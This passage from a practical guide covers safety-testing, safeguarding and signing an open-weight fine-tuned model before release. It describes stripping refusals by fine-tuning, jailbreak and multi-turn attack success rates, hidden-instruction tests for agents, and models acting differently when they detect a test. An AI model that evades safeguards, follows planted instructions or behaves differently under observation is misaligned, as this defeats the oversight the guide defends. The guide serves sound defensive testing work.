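Many makers give only the first. A sentence about "filtering harmful content" with no numbers shouldn't determine which model a builder chooses. An 8-billion-parameter model is also much less capable than frontier models, so for most projects the licence, the file format and the maker's identity should come first, with filtering as a tiebreaker.

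The developers do control the data they add. They can run a short blocklist over their 20,000 question-and-answer pairs in minutes on a laptop and read every match themselves. A team that fine-tunes on chemistry or security material needs this check more than one that trains a recipe assistant.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers teach most chat models to refuse harmful requests by training them on examples of polite refusals, or by rewarding them for declining, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. This works against someone who only types a harmful question. The training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring the old answers back.

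Removing refusals no longer takes much skill. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it once took a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Users can also download models that someone else has already modified. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

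Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the next attack makes less progress. Other approaches, such as circuit breaking, disrupt the model's internal handling of a subject. Inventors of these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers test the methods, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many fail within dozens.

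One likely reason for the gap is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Teaching the model falsehoods doesn't seem to help either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed invented biology into the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Scores on the unwanted subject often rose. The researchers suspect the false text still taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

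The example team should leave tamper-resistant training to researchers for now, since it takes expertise the developers lack and may degrade the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss such methods, and they call for more investment in them. That is a reasonable case for funders, but it doesn't give a small team a tool to install this year.

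The team can easily train ordinary refusals into its model, and it needs to because its own fine-tuning may weaken those in the base model. Bianchi and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), found that including about 3% safety examples in the fine-tuning data substantially improved the behaviour of early Llama models. For the team, that means adding around 600 safety examples to its 20,000 existing ones. The developers can collect these by giving the original base model harmful requests from a public test set, keeping its good refusals and reading each one. At 20 seconds each, the reading takes a little over three hours in total, shared between the developers.

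Too many refusals are also a problem. Bianchi and colleagues found that models given heavy safety training refused safe questions that only looked dangerous, such as how to kill a running computer process. The team should add harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones to the training data, with helpful answers, and test the model on both kinds after training.

### Guard models and the tools around them

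A guard model classifies requests before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user, as acceptable or not. The team can publish a guard model with its main model, or a short script that downloads one and connects it to the main model.

Meta's Llama Guard models are trained on a set list of hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy that the developer writes in plain language, reasons about whether the text breaks it, and gives a label. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, which suits products with unusual rules, such as a children's homework helper. But the reasoning makes each check slower.

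| Guard model | Released | Memory for the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | September 2024 | about 3 GB | Meta's Llama licence |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | July 2024 | 16 GB | Meta's Llama licence |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B (text and images) | April 2025 | 24 GB | Meta's Llama licence |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | October 2025 | fits on a 16 GB card | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | October 2025 | fits on an 80 GB card | Apache 2.0 |

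Developers should check for a newer version before installing any of these, and add the guard's memory requirement to the main model's. The team's model needs 16 GB, so running it beside gpt-oss-safeguard-20b takes a card with more than 32 GB, which few of its users own. The smallest Llama Guard is more realistic for a home computer. If the team hosts a demo itself, it can afford to run the larger guard only in short sessions, because one card at $2 an hour costs about $1,440 a month if it runs continuously.

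Guards are harder to compare on accuracy than on memory use. Their makers test on different prompts and define harm differently, so a high published score may be a poor guide to how a guard performs on recipes or legal questions. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat its own gpt-oss-safeguard. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once, the model got every label right in fewer than half of the cases.

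A team can run its own small test in an evening. If the true rate of false alarms is 2%, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to place the rate roughly between 1% and 3%. The team should use requests like those it expects from its users, since a general test set won't contain the odd phrases of a particular trade or hobby.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched in February 2025 to build free moderation software that companies would otherwise each write for themselves. Its tools include Osprey, which applies rules to events on a platform as they happen, and Coop, which gives human reviewers a queue of items to judge. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where developers share what they learn about models like it. Osprey and Coop suit a service with a steady flow of posts and someone to review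 them. A small team that only releases model weights for download will get more from the community's advice on writing policies.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the guard flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so about 1 in 22 of its 2,093 flags is correct.

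The guard performs well, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Cutting false alarms therefore improves the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few harmful requests. If the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, about half of all flags would be correct. Raising detection from 95% to 100% instead would hardly change the share.

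A second check on the flagged requests also helps. If a slower guard with the same error rates checked all 2,093, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, about 90 real cases and 40 false alarms would remain, so roughly two flags in three would be right. However, the two guards together would catch 90% of harmful requests instead of 95%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the same phrases tend to cause errors in both models.

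Developers should consider these numbers when deciding how the application responds to a flag. Reading all 2,093 flagged messages at 20 seconds each would take a reviewer nearly 12 hours. Banning every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people, since someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would be flagged about once a day. A gentler response, such as asking the user to rephrase or showing a helpline number for messages about self-harm, does little damage when the guard is wrong.

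### Whether to ship safeguards that users can remove

In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, says the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. He is right about anyone determined to misuse a model, who can delete the guard, train away the refusals or download a copy from someone who has already done so. A long list of safeguards can also make a release look safer than it is.

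Casper and colleagues accept this, yet call outside filters very valuable to release with a model. CISA expects well-meaning deployers to leave protections on, and most people who run a small chatbot probably fit that description. They don't want it to insult customers or give a distressed teenager instructions for self-harm. Without a ready-made filter, many would run the model with none. There are also legitimate reasons to remove a filter. After the July break-in, closed models failed Hugging Face's defenders because the models' safeguards misclassified the defenders' work as an attack.

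Even a small obstacle may deter people who act on impulse. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. Nobody knows how many people the extra effort deters, and the number may be small because anyone can find thousands of stripped models with a search.

The example team should ship the refusals and an optional small guard, switched on in its sample code, because they take only a few evenings to add and protect the people most likely to use the model. It should ignore both when deciding whether the model is safe to publish. People will remove the safeguards soon after release, and a model that is dangerous without them will then be dangerous, so the team has to test it with them removed.

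## Testing the model and deciding whether to release it

The example team has trained its model. Nobody can recall it once it is public, so the tests come before the upload. They should find faults that the developers can still fix, and show what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals and its guard. Before running any tests, the developers should write down which results they will accept, because a bad score is easy to explain away after months of evening work.

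### A test plan in five steps

In the first step of the plan, the team asks the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions. A few thousand public questions on general knowledge, reading and arithmetic show whether the model has become worse at ordinary tasks. A large drop often points to a training mistake, such as a wrong chat template. The team should also give both models harmful requests, which they should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which they should answer. This comparison matters because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage.

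Small differences in refusal rates can be due to chance. If the base model refuses 475 of 500 harmful requests and the new one refuses 470, the drop could easily be luck. A drop to 455, from 95% to 91%, is more than chance would usually produce.

The team should next test the model with attack prompts, or jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as a role-play or in an unusual encoding. Automated tools can send thousands of them. The tests should also include conversations, because single prompts make a model look safer than it is. Cisco tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over several turns worked 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts. The multi-turn success rates ranged from about 26% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 93% for Mistral Large 2. Cisco used its own commercial testing product and sells defences against such attacks, which is a reason for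 some caution about the exact rates.

If the model will act as an agent, with access to tools such as email or a web browser, the team should also test how it uses them. The team can connect the model to a fake inbox and file store inside a container, hide an instruction in one of the documents, and count how often the model follows it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) covers other threats to agents, such as false information planted in an agent's memory. A team whose model only answers questions can skip these tests.

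Most small teams can also skip tests of dangerous knowledge unless the base model's maker reports worrying scores or the fine-tuning data covers biology, chemistry or hacking. In either case, the team should compare its model with the base on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that cover topics related to dangerous ones without asking for real instructions. It shouldn't write its own dangerous questions, because a small team can't judge the answers and may create the material it is worried about.

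As the last test, people should try the finished model on the tasks it was built for. For a recipe assistant, five home cooks could each spend two hours asking about allergies, undercooked chicken and home canning. A confident but wrong answer about canning could make someone seriously ill, and an attack tool wouldn't look for one. The team should save every prompt that causes a problem so it can rerun them all on the next version.

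### The free tools and what they produce

No single tool covers the whole plan, but two or three are enough.

| Tool | Use it for | What it produces | How it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's evaluation harness | Comparing the two models on standard questions | A table of scores with margins of error | Mostly by matching the correct answer |
| Inspect | Standard questions, refusals and tool use | A log of every question, answer and score | By matching answers or with another model |
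| garak | A broad scan with known attack prompts | A failure rate for each type of attack, a full report and a list of successful attacks | By string matching in many tests |
| PyRIT | Planned attacks over several turns | Saved conversations with scores and explanations | Mostly with another model |
| Petri | Open-ended conversations with simulated users and tools | Scored transcripts and a summary | With another model |

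Inspect is the best general choice. It has a permissive licence and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The tool is clearly maintained, since the institute published ten versions in September 2026 and updated the separate library of evaluations on 23 November, as its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) shows. Frequent releases can change how a test works, so the team should pin one version for all the models it compares. EleutherAI's harness does less but is simpler to run on a downloaded model. The team should check the date of the harness's latest release before relying on it.

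garak needs the least knowledge of attacks. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes about twenty families of probes, or automated tests, including one for invented software packages and another for repeated training data. The tool can load a Hugging Face model locally and runs every probe unless told otherwise, which takes a long time, so the team should choose the ones that fit its model. Version 0.15.0 was current in June 2026.

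PyRIT takes more work. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* describes it as a framework for security professionals and engineers. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) found that PyRIT had no formal report format, whereas garak recorded each prompt, answer and verdict in detail. PyRIT has changed a lot since then. *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubin Lake, dates version 1.0 to July 2026 and version 1.1 to September, and warns that experts still have to interpret the results. The example team can leave PyRIT out unless it builds an agent.

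Petri uses one model, the auditor, to play the user and simulate the tools. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company gave the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Version 3.0, released at the same time, works with Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth. It also has an add-on called Dish that makes scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Petri needs a capable auditor, which usually means paying for a larger model.

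### How far to trust the automatic grades

20,000 answers are too many to read by hand, so most of these tools use a judge, a language model that labels each answer as harmful or not. Judges often do well on data their makers choose, but much worse on the strange text that attacks produce.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B. People then labeled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of the answers harmful, or about 22% (the paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round). Four other automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

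That result covers only difficult cases. The sample left out every answer that the first judge rated safe. Most of those were probably plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so a judge would have a lower error rate over a whole test. The human labels also measured whether the model complied with a request, so an answer with useless instructions could still count as harmful.

Sampling several answers per prompt makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and the tool samples ten answers per prompt, about 18% of prompts that produce only harmless answers will get at least one flag. garak samples ten by default and marks a test as failed if any attempt produces a bad answer. The team should therefore look at the failure rate and ignore the word "FAIL" beside it.

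Two judges can also give very different results. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested models with multi-turn attacks, using Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as judges. The attack success rates they measured differed by about 30% for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A report that a model "resists 80% of attacks" is hard to interpret unless it names the judge.

The team can deal with much of this in one evening. It should use the same judge for every version of the model and read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers from each, which takes a little over three hours for three versions. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 20,000 answers, but only 30 of the 100 flagged answers the team reads are harmful. The corrected figure is 180 harmful answers, or 0.9% instead of 3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends this correction, but the correction accounts only for false alarms. If one of the 100 unflagged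 answers is also harmful, the judge may have missed about 194 harmful answers.

### What 300 clean answers prove

A model that passes all 300 of its tests could still fail 1% of the time. If it fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

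A general shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. At a 1% failure rate, a model that handles 10,000 conversations a week would fail in about 100 of them.

The tests have to be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt usually aren't. Thirty prompts with ten answers each make 300 answers. If the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, these count as only 30 tests, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 10% when none are flagged. Adding different prompts is more useful than sampling more answers to the same ones. A judge that misses one harmful answer in five also raises the limit, from 1% to 1.25% after 300 independent, unflagged answers.

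The rule also applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker keeps trying prompts until one works, rather than choosing them at random, so no number of tests without a failure can set an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed.

### A test budget for the example team

The cost of a test is the number of prompts multiplied by the samples per prompt, the tokens per sample and the price per token. The team should run the tests on the base model, its own model and a deliberately modified copy.

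If a rented card costs $2 an hour and processes a fairly slow 1,000 tokens a second, it gets through 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about $0.56 per million. The table also uses an assumed price of $3 per million tokens for a larger, paid model as judge and auditor. Prices change often, so the team should put in its own figures.

| Test | Prompts or answers | Samples | Tokens each | Total for three versions | Cost |
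|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill | 5,000 | 1 | 600 | 9 million | $5 |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 3 | 600 | 5.4 million | $3 |
| Attack prompts | 2,000 | 10 | 600 | 36 million | $20 |
| Judging the refusals and attacks | 23,000 | 1 | 900 | 62.1 million | $186 |
| Conversations with an auditor | 100 | 1 | 60,000 | 18 million | $54 |

The total is about 268 dollars, and grading makes up more than two thirds of it. If the team runs a free guard model as the judge on its own rented card, grading costs about 35 dollars and the total falls to about 117. A local judge also avoids the risk of account suspension. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

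The team will probably have to repeat some tests after fixing the problems they reveal. It should set aside about 550 dollars for two full rounds, on top of the money it keeps for repeating the fine-tuning.

### Testing a copy with its safeguards removed

Tests on the unmodified model show how it behaves when people use it as published, but not what it can do once someone has trained the refusals away. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can't fully assess an open-weight model without testing it after tampering. They also warn that without these tests, developers can get good results with superficial safeguards.

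OpenAI ran the best-known exercise of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models. The modified versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. They did slightly better than other open models in some biology tests. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model. The company chose the tests and the threshold itself, and it had expertise and computing power that no small team has.

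A small team can do a simpler version. It should train the refusals out of a copy of its model and repeat the tests, including those for dangerous knowledge if they apply. The refusals will almost certainly come off, so the important measure is what the model can do without them. The team should do the same with the base model. If both stripped copies score equally low on a dangerous subject, publishing the fine-tuned model adds little to what is already available. If the fine-tuned copy scores clearly higher, the extra knowledge came from the fine-tuning data. The team should delete both copies afterwards.

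Casper and colleagues point to two toolkits from 2025, by Hossain and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, that subject models to several kinds of tampering. Neither covers every method, and the results can depend heavily on details such as the training settings. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because someone else may succeed with different settings. Before testing, the team should read the base model's licence, since some developers of open models place legal obstacles in the way of good-faith safety tests.

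Ordinary changes to the model also need testing. Casper and colleagues list quantization and model merging among the modifications that can impair safety. Many people will run a quantized version of the team's model because the full 16 gigabytes won't fit on their graphics cards. The developers should make a 4-bit version and run the refusal tests on it, which costs about a dollar plus the cost of grading.

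### What the makers of popular models report

A small team would save a lot of work if the base model's maker had already published such tests. To see what makers publish, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose language models in 2025. They then read the reports on each organisation's most downloaded model as of October 2025.

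| Safeguard or test | Models whose reports mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tests after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing the model after release | 0 |

The six accounts of data selection ranged from a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some described later safety training but not any filtering of the original data. Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video models, most of which researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only two of the reports on these models mentioned safety in choosing the data.

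A company may have taken steps it didn't report, and the survey didn't assess whether the reported methods worked. Several of the companies publish separate guard models, which the survey left out. The figures are more than a year old, so the team should read the current report on its base model, though it probably won't find anything there about how the model behaves after tampering.

### Who could test for builders who can't

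The makers of base models are in the best position to run tampering tests. A maker could remove a model's safeguards, test it and publish the result, which would save thousands of fine-tuners from repeating the work. Each would only need to check what its own data had changed.

Hubs could run a basic check on the models that people use. On Hugging Face, about 44,000 repositories draw nearly all the downloads. A refusal test with a local judge would cost about $2.50 per model, or roughly $110,000 in total, even if every one were a chat model the size of the team's. Casper and colleagues say that hubs already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that tampering tests on thousands of different models would be far more expensive. A refusal score would mislead users if a hub displayed it as a safety rating, for the same reason that its "Safe" labels on files can.

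Public institutes have the most expertise, but they concentrate on the most capable models. So far they have helped small builders mainly by releasing free software. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published parts of the system behind its own evaluations, in addition to Inspect. For a team that can't run any of these tools, a university group or another small team is a more realistic partner than an institute. The partner should test the exact commit the builder plans to publish and choose some of the prompts itself.

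### The choices for release

A builder has four basic choices, and only some of them can be reversed.

- **Full release.** Anyone can download the weights. This gives users and researchers the most freedom, and it can't be undone.
- **Gated release.** People must accept terms, and sometimes identify themselves, before they download. Hugging Face offers this as a free setting. The gate stops working once one approved user shares a copy.
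- **Staged release.** A few testers or a hosted demo come first, and the weights follow if nothing serious turns up. The builder can still change its mind during the early stages.
- **No release of the weights.** The builder can offer the model as a hosted service, or publish only its data, code and findings. It keeps control of the model but has to pay for the hosting.

The example team can afford a staged release. Running a demo for three hours every evening for two weeks costs $84 on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour. With the testers' consent, the developers can read the conversations, which they can't do with downloaded copies. Because the testing is private, it doesn't use up any of the six weeks or so of public interest that follow a release.

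More technical forms of staged release exist, but they don't suit small builders yet. One keeps part of the model on the developer's server, which slows every reply, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another encrypts the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues say current systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the team's model.

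### Tiered release and the burden on small builders

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's release should depend on its risk. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a defined risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, as with some collections of medical and genetic data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. Developers shouldn't release a model if none of these options would be safe.

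The proposal leaves the thresholds mainly to public AI safety institutes to work out. Without common thresholds, each company decides for itself. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general tests. Those tests didn't measure weapons risk, so they don't show that R1 was as dangerous, but there was no shared test that could settle the question.

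Small builders have good reason to worry about gates. If 500 people ask for access and each request takes five minutes to check, the three developers would spend about 42 hours on checks, more than they would spend on all the testing. A large company can hire someone to check requests. Gates also shut out users who have no university or employer to vouch for them, including many of the hobbyists and volunteers for whom open models are most useful. Özcan and colleagues accept that such systems need continuing money, monitoring and infrastructure, and say that developers who believe in openness should be prepared to pay for them.

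The best reply to this objection is that duties can grow with a model's capability. Under the proposal, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter recipe assistant would stay in the open tier, and its makers would never have to run a gate. The EU AI Act already works somewhat like this, since it reserves its heaviest duties for models trained with the most computation. This answers the objection for nearly all small builders today, provided they don't need an expensive evaluation to prove their model is below the threshold. For instance, a fine-tuned model could keep its base model's tier unless the builder had trained it on a listed subject such as virology.

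Size would still be only a rough guide to danger, since a small model built for biology may pose more risk than a large one built for conversation. Small models are also getting better, so a fixed threshold that exempts hobbyists now may cover them in a few years. By then someone else would have to provide the tests and run the gates, or small builders would have to leave those subjects to larger organisations.

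### The example team's decision

For this team, the reasonable default is two weeks of demo followed by a full release. It should go ahead if the model meets these conditions:

- It has lost no more ordinary skill than the team agreed to accept.
- It refuses harmful requests about as often as the base model, in both the full and the 4-bit version, and still answers the harmless ones.
- Its stripped copy shows no clear gain in dangerous knowledge over the stripped base model.
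- The testers have found no serious fault that remains unfixed.

If refusals have weakened, the team can add safety examples and use its reserve to train again. If the stripped copy has gained dangerous knowledge, the team should find and remove the data responsible, then retrain from the original base model, because further training of the current version may only hide what it learned. If the gain remains after retraining, the team should keep the weights private. Restricting downloads to approved users wouldn't be enough, since three people working in the evenings can't vet strangers well enough to keep the files from spreading.

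## Packaging, signing and documenting the release

The example team's model has passed its tests and a two-week demo. Its files are still on the rented training machine, mixed with logs and half-finished versions. The team now has to make a package that a stranger can load safely and trace back to the team. It should write the documentation before signing anything, because a model signature normally covers every file in the package, and editing any of them later makes verification fail.

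### A clean folder with a fixed version

Developers should start with an empty folder and copy in only what users need, since it's easy to miss something when deleting files from a full one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that means the weights in safetensors (often four files of about 4 GB each), the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template, the licence and the documentation. Hugging Face's training software also leaves pickle files that users don't need, such as `optimizer.pt` and `training_args.bin`. `training_args.bin` may contain the team's hub token if a developer supplied it as a training setting.

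Next, the team should load the saved weights, turn off random sampling and repeat ten of its test questions. The answers should match those of the model it tested. The team should also run Gitleaks on the new folder. If it uploaded trial versions to a private repository, it should create a new repository for the release, because making the old one public would expose its history, including deleted files.

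The release needs a version number, such as 1.0.0, in the documentation and as a tag on the hub. Attackers can move tags, as they did with Trivy's, so careful users will pin the full commit hash instead. The team should publish that hash on its own website, because adding it to the documentation would create a new commit with a different hash.

Finally, the developers should hash the weights on the training machine, copy the folder to the laptop they use for publishing, and hash the weights again there. If the hashes match, the weights didn't change during the copy.

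### What a useful model card contains

A model card is a document that describes a model to its users. On Hugging Face, it is the repository's README file, and the hub reads the licence, datasets and base model from a few lines at the top. The table shows the minimum a card should contain for a recipe assistant, with invented results.

| Part of the card | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answers questions about home cooking in English. Don't use it to plan medical diets. |
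| Limits | Gave an unsafe time or temperature in 3 of 40 questions about home canning. Further training can remove its refusals. |
| Data origin | The base model's name and commit, the source and licence of each fine-tuning dataset, and any part whose origin is unknown |
| Tests | Refused 470 of 500 harmful requests, against 475 for the base model. Names the test set, the judge and the date. |
| Safe loading | Two or three lines of code that load safetensors with remote code off, plus the command that verifies the signature |
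| Contact | An email address for reports and the time within which the team will reply |

The limits section of the model card deserves the most time. It should give the failure rate on canning questions, which helps people decide whether to use the model. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate output" doesn't help them, because it is true of every language model. The card should also list tests the team didn't run, such as multi-turn attacks, so that users don't assume the team ran them.

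The forged Privacy Filter's page asked users to run a script, which genuine loading instructions should never do. If the genuine model card shows only a few lines of ordinary code, users are more likely to notice a forgery.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signatures that cover a whole model. The foundation behind the OSPS Baseline supports it, and a free Python tool called `model_signing` creates and checks the signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. The tool signs a model in four steps:

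1. **Hashes.** It computes a hash of each file, by default with SHA-256, an algorithm that turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
2. **Manifest.** It lists the path and hash of every file in a standard format, the in-toto statement.
3. **Signature.** It signs the manifest with a private key and puts both in an envelope format called DSSE. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
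4. **Bundle.** It adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one small file, usually `model.sig`.

To verify a download, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the user's files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. A changed, missing or unexpected file makes verification fail. The bundle is separate from the weights, so it works with any file format.

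Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that if developers sign each file separately, people could combine signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights with an old chat template. Signing a single manifest that covers all the files prevents this.

The tool can leave chosen files out of the signature. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* uses the README as its example. Leaving the README out would let the team correct a typo without signing again, but an attacker with access to the repository could also add a malicious command to it while the signature stayed valid. The team should therefore sign the README too.

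### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

Someone has to hold the private key. With an ordinary key pair, the team creates the key once and keeps it secret for as long as it publishes models. Sigstore, a free open-source signing service, replaces the stored key with a login:

1. The tool creates a temporary key pair on the laptop and opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account's email address. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
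3. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and certificate. The log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Developers call this keyless signing, although a key exists for a few minutes.

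| | Sigstore login | Ordinary key pair |
|---|---|---|
| What the team must protect | The login account | The private key, for years |
| What a user must know | The signer's email address and login provider | The signer's public key |
| What a thief can do | Sign while in control of the account, with every signature in a public log | Sign at any time, with no public record |
| What signing depends on | Sigstore's servers and the login provider | Nothing outside the team |
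| What the team makes public | An email address, permanently | The public key |

Getting the right public key to users is an old problem. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, suggests that PGP, the oldest widely used signing system, looks bad at this partly because newer tools aren't designed to do it at all. Sigstore makes the problem easier by letting users check a signature against an email address, which is simpler to publish and recognise than a key, but users still have to find out which address is genuine. Sigstore also relies on a central log, which Josefsson doesn't consider a major problem because outsiders can monitor it.

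Sigstore suits the example team better, since three part-time developers are more likely to lose or leak a key than to need to sign offline. They should sign with an account created for the project, because its address stays in the log permanently. Two developers should each add a passkey to that account so the team can still sign if one leaves. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity. If nobody on the team remembers making a signature, someone else has probably got into the account.

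### The 16-gigabyte model as an example

Hashing the team's 16 GB model takes 16 seconds at 1 GB per second, a realistic speed when the files are still in the computer's memory. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time verification adds to a download on a cloud server with 32 GB of memory. Hashing 14 GB after the download took 13.3 seconds. With 140 GB, the server had to read everything from a slow disk again, and the speed fell to about 0.12 GB per second. At that rate, hashing the team's model would take a little over two minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, even for the largest model.

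A two-minute wait is acceptable for a user verifying one download but may be too long for a service that checks its model at every start. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a processor needed up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm, to hash a model with only 1.6 billion parameters. Their software hashes on the graphics card instead and was up to 269 times as fast as the processor-based baseline.

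If an attacker changes one byte in the third weight file, the file's SHA-256 hash changes and verification fails. Comparing the hashes with the manifest shows that the third file changed, but not where. The tool can instead hash each file in 1 GB pieces, which narrows down the location and lets the processor work on several pieces at once, but makes the manifest longer.

The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but the team's signature would no longer match, so the attacker would have to sign the altered manifest themselves. Anyone with a Google account can do that, and the result is a valid signature under the attacker's email address.

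The user therefore has to know the team's address and login provider before verifying, and shouldn't take them from the repository, because a forged release will pass verification if the user copies the address from the forger's page. The team should publish both details on its website and on GitHub.

The user also needs to know that a signature should exist, since an attacker who controls the repository can delete it. Kliukovkin notes that an older version still has a valid signature. If the team fixed a fault in version 1.1, an attacker could put back version 1.0 and verification would succeed. Users can catch this by comparing the version number or commit hash with the one on the team's website.

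### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone in control of the team's account signed these exact files. A model that has a backdoor or gives dangerous answers can also have a valid signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

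A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest. CoSAI's approach lets users decide whose signed claims to believe and trust a signer less after a false claim. This works best for publishers with a reputation. The signature on the example team's first model is of little use to strangers, who have never heard of the team. Signing becomes more useful with the second release, when users can check that both came from the same account.

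The signature doesn't show how the model was trained either. Google (2025) says model signing protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an attacker had altered the weights on the rented machine before the team hashed them, the team would have signed the altered version. This is why CoSAI recommends signing as soon as possible after training. A reasonable compromise for a small team is to hash on the training machine and sign on a cleaner laptop, which avoids logging in to the signing account from a machine that has run other people's code.

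A signature can clear the team if someone else altered the files, but it also makes it harder for the team to deny that a faulty file is its own. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence.

### Quantized copies need their own signature

The team's signature doesn't cover the quantized versions that many home users will download, often from a stranger. If users could quantize the signed weights themselves and get identical bytes, they could verify the stranger's file.

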